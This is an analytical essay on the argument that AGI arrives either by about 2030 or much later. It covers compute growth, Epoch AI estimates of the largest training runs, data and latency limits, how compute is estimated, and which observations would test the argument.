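# Will AGI come by about 2030 or much later? Observations that would test the argument

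## The argument and the outcomes that would count against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Developers had not built it by late 2026, and forecasters disagree by decades about when they will. According to the scaling-window argument, AGI will either arrive by about 2030, while the computing power used for AI is growing very fast, or probably arrive much later, because that growth has to slow. This contradicts the common assumption that AGI is about as likely to arrive in one five-year period as in the next. Much of what the argument relies on can be observed, including chip sales, data-centre construction, company accounts and the performance of each new model. By the early 2030s, those records should make it mostly clear whether the argument was sound, provided people agree beforehand on what would count against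 it.

Benjamin Todd gives a recent statement of the argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. The argument can be summarised as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Recent progress in AI depends on fast growth in computing power ("compute") and in research staff.
2. That growth must slow around 2028–2032.
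3. Before then, AI may or may not become able to sustain its own progress, either by earning enough to pay for the next round of compute or by doing the research itself.

Conclusion: if AI does not become able to do this, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year falls.

### Compute, algorithms and the yearly chance of AGI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train one model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Todd estimates that training compute grows more than fourfold a year. At fourfold, it increases tenfold about every twenty months.

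Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. Todd puts the saving at threefold a year. Multiplying this by the annual growth in training compute gives roughly twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

Todd thinks the supply of chip-making machines could limit growth in compute to about 50 per cent a year from 2029. He estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply. The figures above give roughly the same results. Twelvefold growth a year produces a 144-fold gain in two years. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the same gain takes 3.3 years. If algorithmic improvement also slows to 1.5-fold a year, it takes a little over six years.

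Why would algorithms slow at all? Partly because researchers need compute to run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this. Their measure of capability is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They write it as Y = F(AC), where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and AC is therefore effective compute. For A they borrow an equation from the economics of ideas:

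dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, and F is a power law, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

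This is the strictest form of the dependence premise, and it rests on the contestable assumption that experiments limit algorithmic progress and researchers do not. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-feeding acceleration in AI software. In an appendix, they add research labour as a second input. Slower compute growth then slows progress proportionally only if labour growth slows too, and it would not slow if AI systems took over the research.

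The conclusion of the scaling-window argument is about a hazard rate, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) provides a formal basis for it. The paper treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which might have produced AGI. In one version, a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the compute behind the largest systems; in another, it is a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years. Davidson uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. In the compute version, a year in which compute quadruples contains about 3.4 times as many trials as a year in which it grows by 50 per cent. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10 per cent at the faster pace, it is about 3 per cent at the slower one. Davidson does not think research literally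 works like a series of lottery draws, but any model in which success depends on proportional growth in inputs will behave similarly.

### Which AGI

A forecast of AGI by 2030 cannot be scored until the parties agree on what AGI is, and the definitions in use differ a good deal. 80,000 Hours describes a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Davidson asks for programs that match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost than the human. A system could meet the first definition but fail the second for years only because it costs more than a human.

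The third premise uses yet another threshold, which is AI that contributes enough to AI research to keep progress going. When Todd writes that the annual probability will drop after 2028–2032, he means the probability of "AI capable of contributing to AI research". Such AI could arrive well before a system able to do most office jobs.

These differences can move a forecast by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI academic expected AGI in 2047 or in 2116, depending on the definition. As of late 2026, AI has solved important open problems in mathematics, yet by Todd's account the leading models manage only three-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability on a widely used set of coding, cybersecurity and AI-research tasks. Someone could declare AGI in 2029 because of results like those in mathematics,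 while someone else could deny it in 2034 because models were still unreliable on longer tasks.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) avoids some of this by forecasting milestones of increasing capability. An Automated Coder replaces a project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the project's human researchers obsolete. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is somewhat stricter than AGI as defined above. The coder and researcher milestones bear on whether AI can sustain its own progress, so a scorer should record their dates separately from AGI's.

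### An either/or claim and how it could come out

The argument predicts that AGI will come either by about 2030 or much later, which is hard to refute. AGI in 2029 would fit the prediction, and so would AGI in 2060 or no AGI by 2031. Read literally, the third premise excludes nothing, since AI either will or will not become able to sustain progress. It has content only because it implies that nothing else could sustain it. AGI arriving in the years just after the slowdown would count against the argument, but would not refute it, because the prediction is qualified by "probably". Todd also allows for arrival in between, since one of the article's scenarios, given a very rough 30 per cent chance, has transformative AI arriving after the fast case but before 2036.

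We also can't observe a hazard rate. AGI will arrive at most once, and we can infer little from a single date about the yearly chances before it. So we mostly have to test the argument's premises, which concern things people can measure.

If AGI arrives by 2030, the first of the argument's two outcomes will have occurred, but the predicted ceiling on compute will be untested because growth will not have reached it. It might never be tested, since AGI could help design chips and build factories, and nobody would learn how far compute would have grown without that help. Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 for quite different reasons would deserve the same credit.

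If 2033 comes with no AGI and compute still growing as fast as in 2026, the ceiling premise has failed. Rapid growth in 2030 would not be enough to show this, because it is compatible with a window that runs to 2032. With inputs still multiplying in 2033, the argument would give no reason to think the yearly chance of AGI had fallen, so the absence of AGI alone would not give sceptics a strong case. They would have one only if capabilities had flattened despite all the extra compute. That would also count against the first premise, since more compute would no longer bring the gains it used to.

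A third possibility is that growth in compute slows but progress in capabilities does not, which would count against the dependence premise. This would take time to establish. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that laboratories can keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total stock slows, by giving training a larger share. The argument would fail if human researchers had found a method that needed less compute, but it would survive if AI systems were doing the research, because AI would then have become able to sustain progress.

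Slight evidence already suggests that progress in capability doesn't always follow growth in compute. Todd reports that time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since, while chip sales grew more slowly than during their 2023 surge. He credits reinforcement learning for the change. I consider this weak evidence, though, because reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and uses most of it now, so the compute behind the new method was itself growing very fast.

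AGI might also arrive soon after compute growth slows, in which case "much later" would be wrong even though all three premises could still be true. Progress continues during slow growth, and the time it takes to reach AGI depends on how much more effective compute is needed, which the premises don't specify. In the case above, where compute and algorithms each improve 1.5-fold a year, developers would reach AGI in under three years if it needs ten times more effective compute than they have when the slowdown begins, and in eight and a half years if it needs a thousand times more. It seems fair to count arrival before 2036, the edge of Todd's middle scenario, as "soon".

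Finally, compute and progress may both slow, with no AGI. The argument implies this outcome, so it would be real support, though we would need to check which slowed first. If the scaling-window argument is right, compute should slow first. In the sceptical case that Todd sketches, disappointing progress causes the slowdown in compute, because AI stays poor at ill-defined work over long periods, revenue stops growing, and investors then lose interest in paying for more compute. Totals for 2032 might look the same in both cases. A slowdown that followed a war over Taiwan or a legal ban would do little to test the ceiling premise, which is that growth must slow even if governments leave it alone.

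### Four rival forecasts

Forecasts about the inputs themselves fall into four groups, and they disagree about what the records will look like.

Progress would stall abruptly only if an input ran out or disappeared, not if it merely became more expensive. Training text might run out. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained in 2026 with 4×10²⁷ FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, while the whole unfiltered Common Crawl archive of the web held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can repeat text several times, and Todd thinks reinforcement learning largely removes the problem because models generate their own checked solutions to learn from. War could also cut off the supply of chips, since an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of the factories that make leading AI chips. Without such a war, a stall seems the weakest of the four possibilities.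 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since even flat spending would keep adding chips to the world's stock for years.

The case for a gradual taper is better developed. One reason to expect a taper is the lead time between deciding to invest in compute and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and that investors who want to see returns before committing more will wait longer at each step. These longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, on OpenAI's recent trend, to around 2035, though Epoch AI allows that the effect could be half as large. A second reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic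 have been growing their compute faster than the world total, which cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that if they began with 20 per cent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80 per cent within five years, and after that could grow little faster than world supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that yearly growth in AI compute, historically 3.4-fold, will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031.

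Epoch AI has also provided much of the argument that AI scaling will not hit a ceiling this decade. Its *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data and energy will likely continue to 2030. Its earlier *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would by then allow a training run of between 10²⁹ and 5×10³⁰ FLOP, or 5,000 to 300,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Both analyses stop at 2030, so their conclusions are compatible with Todd's argument.

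The remaining view is that progress need not depend on compute growth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent AI from improving AI algorithms at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of hardware. The AI Futures Project takes an intermediate position. In most simulations for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software, but slower growth in compute still reduces the pace.

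The table shows what each view implies for the years up to about 2032. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year.

| Evidence | Abrupt stall | Gradual taper | No ceiling this decade | Progress without compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | The record stands for two years or more | New records, by shrinking multiples | Four- to fivefold growth a year, reaching 10²⁹ FLOP or more around 2030 | Any size; smaller runs beat older, larger ones |
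| Data centres | Developers abandon half-built sites | The record site takes a year or more to double in capacity | The record keeps doubling about every seven months | No firm prediction |
| Chip sales | Flat or falling within a year or two | Yearly growth slides from 2.5-fold towards 1.5-fold | Growth stays near 2.5-fold to 2030 | No firm prediction |
| Company accounts | Capital spending drops | Capital spending rises by a smaller percentage each year | Capital spending keeps its pace and revenue covers it | Revenue keeps rising after capital spending levels off |
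| Capability measurements | Sharp slowing, after a lag | Time-horizon doubling drifts from four months towards eight | Doubling stays near four months | Doubling holds or quickens after compute slows |
| AI's part in AI research | Too small to make up for the lost compute | Makes up for some of it | No firm prediction | Large enough to make up for all of it, unless a new human method does |

Hardware records can distinguish between the first three columns, but they are nearly useless for testing the fourth. Only the last two rows can test the fourth column, and only once growth in compute has slowed.

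### How much slowing counts

Todd expects progress to slow gradually rather than halt. That is sensible, but it means almost any dip could be taken as confirmation. An earlier warning had the same problem. In January 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the previous decade's growth in training compute could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun". Its figures show a 600,000-fold rise between a 2012 model and a 2020 one, or about 5.3-fold a year. Training compute has since grown four- to fivefold a year, which confirms the warning only if a decline too small to hold AI back counts.

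The choice of measure matters as much as the size of the drop. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed yearly growth of 2.5-fold for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, about 3.3-fold for the largest single data centre, threefold for OpenAI's compute spending and fourfold for Anthropic's. Training compute is a poor main measure because its growth can slow for reasons unrelated to supply. Developers have been lengthening their training runs 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing else changed, reaching that limit would cut fourfold yearly growth in training compute to a little under threefold.

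The world's total stock of AI compute is a better measure. Epoch AI counts it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and it roughly tripled in 2025. Half that growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, is about 1.7-fold a year. Under a reasonable rule, the ceiling premise would pass if growth stays below 1.7-fold for two years running, starting no later than 2032, and fail if growth is still above 2.5-fold at the end of 2032. Anything in between would be inconclusive.

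Some forecasts that seem to support the argument would fall in that middle band. Epoch AI's lead-time estimate goes from the $15 billion of compute OpenAI had in 2025 to a trillion dollars in 2035, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year in money. Chips also become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so computing power would grow nearly twofold a year. Europe 2031 forecasts 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts of electrical capacity, which would count as a pass only if computing per watt improved by less than about 40 per cent a year.

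Capability needs a separate test. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that time horizons grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, halving the growth rate of compute should lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from four months to about eight. The slowdown may take up to two years to reach released models. A doubling time still near four months after that would count against the dependence premise, unless AI had taken over enough of the research to explain it.

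## Estimates of the largest training runs

If compute is nearing a ceiling, the largest training runs should eventually stop growing so fast. A useful benchmark is 2×10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI thought a run of that size would likely be feasible by the end of the decade in its 2024 analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* This is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which in turn used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

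Epoch AI got this number by extending the existing trend. It started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024, and assumed 4.1-fold growth a year for six years. It then considered four things that might prevent a run of that size: electricity, chips, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay when calculations have to happen one after another). It gave an 80 per cent range for each, assuming that runs last two to nine months and that a single developer can get 10 to 40 per cent of the available power and chips.

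| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across the United States | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint on the size of a training run, followed by chips. The low end of Epoch AI's estimates is below 2×10²⁹ FLOP for power, chips and data, so by those estimates there is a fair chance that a run of that size will be impossible. The analysis also leaves open whether anyone would pay for the hardware, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

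### The data and latency limits

To turn a quantity of text into a quantity of compute, Epoch AI uses the "Chinchilla" rule, which states that developers get the most from their compute by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A dataset of D tokens therefore suits a model with D/20 parameters, and the compute is

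C = 6 × D × D/20 = 0.3 D²

Ten times more data supports a run a hundred times larger. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens.

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. That would support a training run of about 8×10²⁸ FLOP, so text alone probably won't be enough. Images and video might make up the difference. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which add a little over 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible, however, and nobody knows how much images help a model to reason. After adjusting for low-quality data and repeated use of the same data, Epoch AI estimates 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, which produces the wide range in the table.

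These figures exclude synthetic data, which is training material that models generate, such as the checked solutions used in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it. If so, a shortage of data would roughly double the compute needed but would not stop training runs from growing. But models trained largely on their own output can get worse, and where that output can't be checked reliably, extra compute may stop improving the data.

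Latency matters because some parts of training have to wait for others. A model learns from data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, so the next batch can't begin until the last has finished. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order and then back again. Each layer needs eight matrix multiplications in all. On a server with eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, of which 9.2 go on passing results between chips. That comes to about 110 microseconds per layer per batch, and buying more servers doesn't reduce it. The shortest possible run is then

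T = t × L × D/B

where t is the delay per layer, L the number of layers, D the number of tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a "critical batch size", beyond which they bring little benefit.

The largest possible run is 6×10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens, a delay of 120 microseconds and nine months of training. Developers have to spread each layer of a very large model over many servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the maximum to 7×10³⁰ FLOP. The range in the table is based on the assumption, which Epoch AI calls speculative, that developers can use bigger batches for bigger models.

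Shorter runs lower this limit further. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers rises with the cube root of the number of parameters. With a fixed batch size, maximum training compute is then proportional to T^(3/2), where T is the length of the run. The maximum for a three-month run would be about a fifth of the nine-month maximum, or roughly 1.3×10³⁰ FLOP. This is still more than six times the yardstick, so latency is unlikely to cause a slowdown before 2030.

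*AI in 2030*, which Epoch AI wrote in 2025 on commission from Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, with training compute still growing four- to fivefold a year. It names investment as the key uncertainty. It projects an earlier shortage of publicly available human text, which could run out before 2027, but treats the shortage as less serious because reinforcement learning needs very little such text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appears to have turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training material for its R1 model.

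### The record since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold. As of September 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released that February, was 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP.

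The largest public estimate has therefore barely risen since early 2025. With fivefold growth, it would have passed 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than before, or developers have carried out larger ones that outsiders cannot measure.

Growth in training compute slowed somewhat in 2025. OpenAI had used about a hundred times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. New methods of reinforcement learning then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keep later training at $2 million.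 OpenAI couldn't quickly apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, because that would have required more experiments and more problems to train on than it had, and competitors were pressing it to release something.

OpenAI also didn't have the chips to spare. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that a GPT-5 run of about 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI told the site that this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Making models a hundred times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold every year.

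This does little to support the ceiling premise. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it was choosing smaller final runs while its total compute grew. Epoch AI also expected training compute to return to its old trend within about a year, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning was growing so quickly. By one estimate it cites, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon use as much as pretraining. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, so the public record can't confirm a return to trend.

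### CSET's forecast of a ceiling

CSET's warning of a slowdown, in *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), is now almost five years old and relied on similar limits. The paper used a trend that OpenAI researchers described in 2018, in which the compute for the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Between the 2012 and 2020 models in CSET's summary, compute grew only 5.3-fold a year, because the 2020 model, GPT-3, had already fallen below the trend line.

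Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026, at Google's prices for rented compute. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would pass GDP only eleven months later. By the end of 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

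The largest training runs did fall behind the trend line, which reached about 9×10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021. No run with a public estimate was that large until 2025. When Grok 4 came out, the line stood at about 4.5×10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times the compute actually used to train Grok 4. Lohn and Musser also estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, their stand-in for GPT-4, would take at least 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP.

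Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected researchers to turn from ever larger runs to better algorithms and specialised applications. They thought the main obstacle was arguably communication between processors, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors. Five years after GPT-3, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 1,600 times as much compute, or 4.4-fold growth a year.

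Measured in orders of magnitude, growth of 4.4-fold a year is about 60 per cent of growth at 11.5-fold, a substantial slowdown but less than the halving proposed above as a test for the world's stock of compute. However, growth may not have slowed at all. A separate 2022 analysis by Epoch AI found that training compute had doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year, since deep learning took off. Against that baseline, growth has held steady or risen slightly. CSET's forecast was right about the trend it used, but that trend may have described only a few unusual models. To avoid the same dispute in 2032, forecasters would have to agree now on a baseline growth rate.

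### What a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take

The size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves, and 40 per cent is a common assumption. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it stores each number in 16 bits. One million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would therefore give

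10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP

At that rate, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 58 million H100-equivalents. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is less precise but about twice as fast, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed. Using 8-bit arithmetic and training for 200 days would reduce that to about 14 million.

In September 2026 the largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. On the first set of assumptions, it could complete a run of 2.4×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hardware for a new record exists, so public estimates don't show one either because developers have chosen not to do a larger run or because they haven't disclosed it.

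The table shows how the record would have to grow if Grok 4 still held it at the end of 2026. The last two columns give the chips needed for the path to 2×10²⁹.

| End of year | Path to 2×10²⁹ FLOP | Path to 10²⁹ FLOP | H100-equivalents, 16-bit, 100 days | H100-equivalents, 8-bit, 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.2×10²⁷ | 1.9×10²⁷ | 0.6 million | 0.2 million |
| 2028 | 1.0×10²⁸ | 7×10²⁷ | 2.9 million | 0.7 million |
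| 2029 | 4.5×10²⁸ | 2.7×10²⁸ | 13 million | 3.2 million |
| 2030 | 2×10²⁹ | 10²⁹ | 58 million | 14 million |

The first path needs about 4.5-fold growth a year, and the second about 3.8-fold. If developers have already completed an undisclosed run of 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, threefold annual growth would be enough to reach 2×10²⁹. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters about an earlier checkpoint, whether anyone will complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

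By 2030 the rival forecasts should differ enough to tell apart. If runs reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and then grow by only 50 per cent a year, the rate to which Todd expects chip supply to limit compute growth, the record at the end of 2030 would be a little over 2×10²⁸, about a ninth of the 2×10²⁹ yardstick. A shortfall in 2028 could be nearly as informative. If the largest run at the end of that year were still below 3×10²⁷ FLOP, reaching 2×10²⁹ would take eightfold growth in each of the next two years, faster than the whole range estimated for the period since 2020.

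A record that stays on the path would be harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one leading run was using only about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing power, so runs can grow faster than the total, but only for some years. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the world's stock grows 2.3-fold, as Epoch AI projected, a single run would use about 70 per cent of the stock by 2030. If the stock triples each year, as it roughly did in 2025, the share would be about 19 per cent. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025.

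The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) fits both the optimists' view and the scaling-window argument. In it, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, by which time the largest cluster costs $200 billion. After that, shortages of power and chips limit investment growth to 20 per cent a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, disappointing progress limits the cost of the largest cluster to $30 billion.

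### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Training for longer is the easiest way to enlarge a run without more chips, but Epoch AI points out that a competitor who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, may overtake a long run before it ends.

Suppose a developer must finish a training run by a fixed date and keep the hardware and methods it starts with. Starting earlier gives it more days of training, but each day achieves less. If improvements multiply what a day of training achieves by g each year, the total is greatest when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips become about 1.3 times as cost-effective, so g is about 3.9 and the best length is about nine months. This agrees with the limit in Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. If its budget also grows 2.5-fold a year, the developer gains even more by waiting, and the best length falls to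 about five months.

Runs may have stopped lengthening well before this. Epoch AI cites recent reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. Extending a run from two months to nine would multiply its compute by 4.5, about one year's growth at the current pace. A developer could make that increase only once.

If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year and budgets stopped growing, the same calculation gives a best training length of about eighteen months. Developers short of chips would have good reason to train for longer, so the largest runs could keep growing for a while after growth in the supply of compute had slowed. Epoch AI's 2024 projection accounts for this by assuming longer runs when power is scarce or chips improve slowly. A scorer should therefore divide each run's compute by its length before drawing conclusions about the ceiling.

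### How outsiders estimate undisclosed runs

The most reliable estimates use the model size and amount of training data that developers disclose. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by each other and by 6 gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer discloses only its hardware and schedule, outsiders can use the calculation from two sections earlier, and if it discloses only a cost, they can divide that by the price of renting chips.

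If a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses that relationship to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. To check the method, Epoch AI predicted the compute of each known model from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5. If compute grows fivefold a year, an average error equals about six months of growth and a fivefold error equals a full year, so no single estimate made this way can show that growth has slowed.

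Even the best-known figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost $490 million, but it relied on public statements from xAI that it describes as often vague. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, those hours give 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP, so the published estimate of 5×10²⁶ implies higher utilisation or some use of faster, less precise arithmetic. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used test scores to estimate 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP. It later gave $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost, which at Grok 4's cost per operation would buy about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly three times the earlier estimate.

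Training compute is also becoming harder to estimate. For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable new models it counted. On its list of 33 models thought to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering. Their test scores reflect that extra compute as well as their training, so the method of estimating training compute from test scores doesn't work for them.

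Training across several sites also makes a run's size harder to estimate. An outsider who counts the chips in one data centre can set an upper limit only on runs that stay within it, and Google was already training Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. Reinforcement learning makes it easier to split a run between sites, because models can generate attempts at problems in one place and learn from them in another.

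It is also becoming less clear which compute to count. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training data. Including it could make the estimate several times larger. Training compute also excludes the compute a developer uses to let a finished model think for longer, which improves performance. By late 2026, the compute behind AI could therefore have been growing rapidly even if the record for the largest training run was flat.

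One response is to estimate a developer's total compute instead of the compute used in a single run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers, covering research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI has also compared the compute spending in the published accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the models that each released a quarter later. These totals are harder to distort by reclassifying work, but they don't show how large any single run was.

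### Disclosure rules that would help

Existing rules were not designed to measure the largest training runs. The EU AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risks", but this threshold can only establish that a run exceeded that size. Grok 4 exceeded it about fiftyfold, and a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would get the same label.

Higher thresholds would be useful if regulators published the number of models above them. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. By 2030, it projects more than 200 in its median scenario and 61 in its conservative one. A count depends less on any single developer than the size of the largest run does. It would also disclose little about individual companies, so it might be easier to agree on.

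To restore the record, a rule would have to make developers report the total FLOP for each major model, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. They would also have to report the dates of the run and the precision of the arithmetic, so that outsiders could tell how much of the growth in compute came from hardware and how much from longer training and faster number formats. Developers might object that this would reveal their methods to competitors. Delaying publication by a year would address much of that objection and still give forecasters the figures for 2030 by the end of 2031.

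## Data-centre sites and their electricity supply

A developer can't easily hide a data centre, even if it keeps the size of its training runs secret. A rack of modern AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The size of the largest site can therefore help show whether growth is tapering, meaning a doubling time of a year or more.

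### How images and permits become estimates

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. Researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or earlier images. They then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, is then

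IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The whole facility, including cooling, needs about 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment at sites run by the largest cloud companies, and about 1.4 times as much elsewhere. Companies often quote the facility's total power, or the total they hope to reach, so a "gigawatt campus" may have much less than a gigawatt of IT power.

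Researchers can check estimates of a data centre's electrical load against the air-quality permit it normally needs for its diesel generators, because the application gives their number and size. Operators have often bought enough generators to carry the full load, but many of the largest AI sites now have fewer, so a permit alone can lead to an underestimate. At one Google building in Omaha, the figure from a permit almost exactly matched the 210 MW of cooling that researchers had inferred from seven towers with two fans each.

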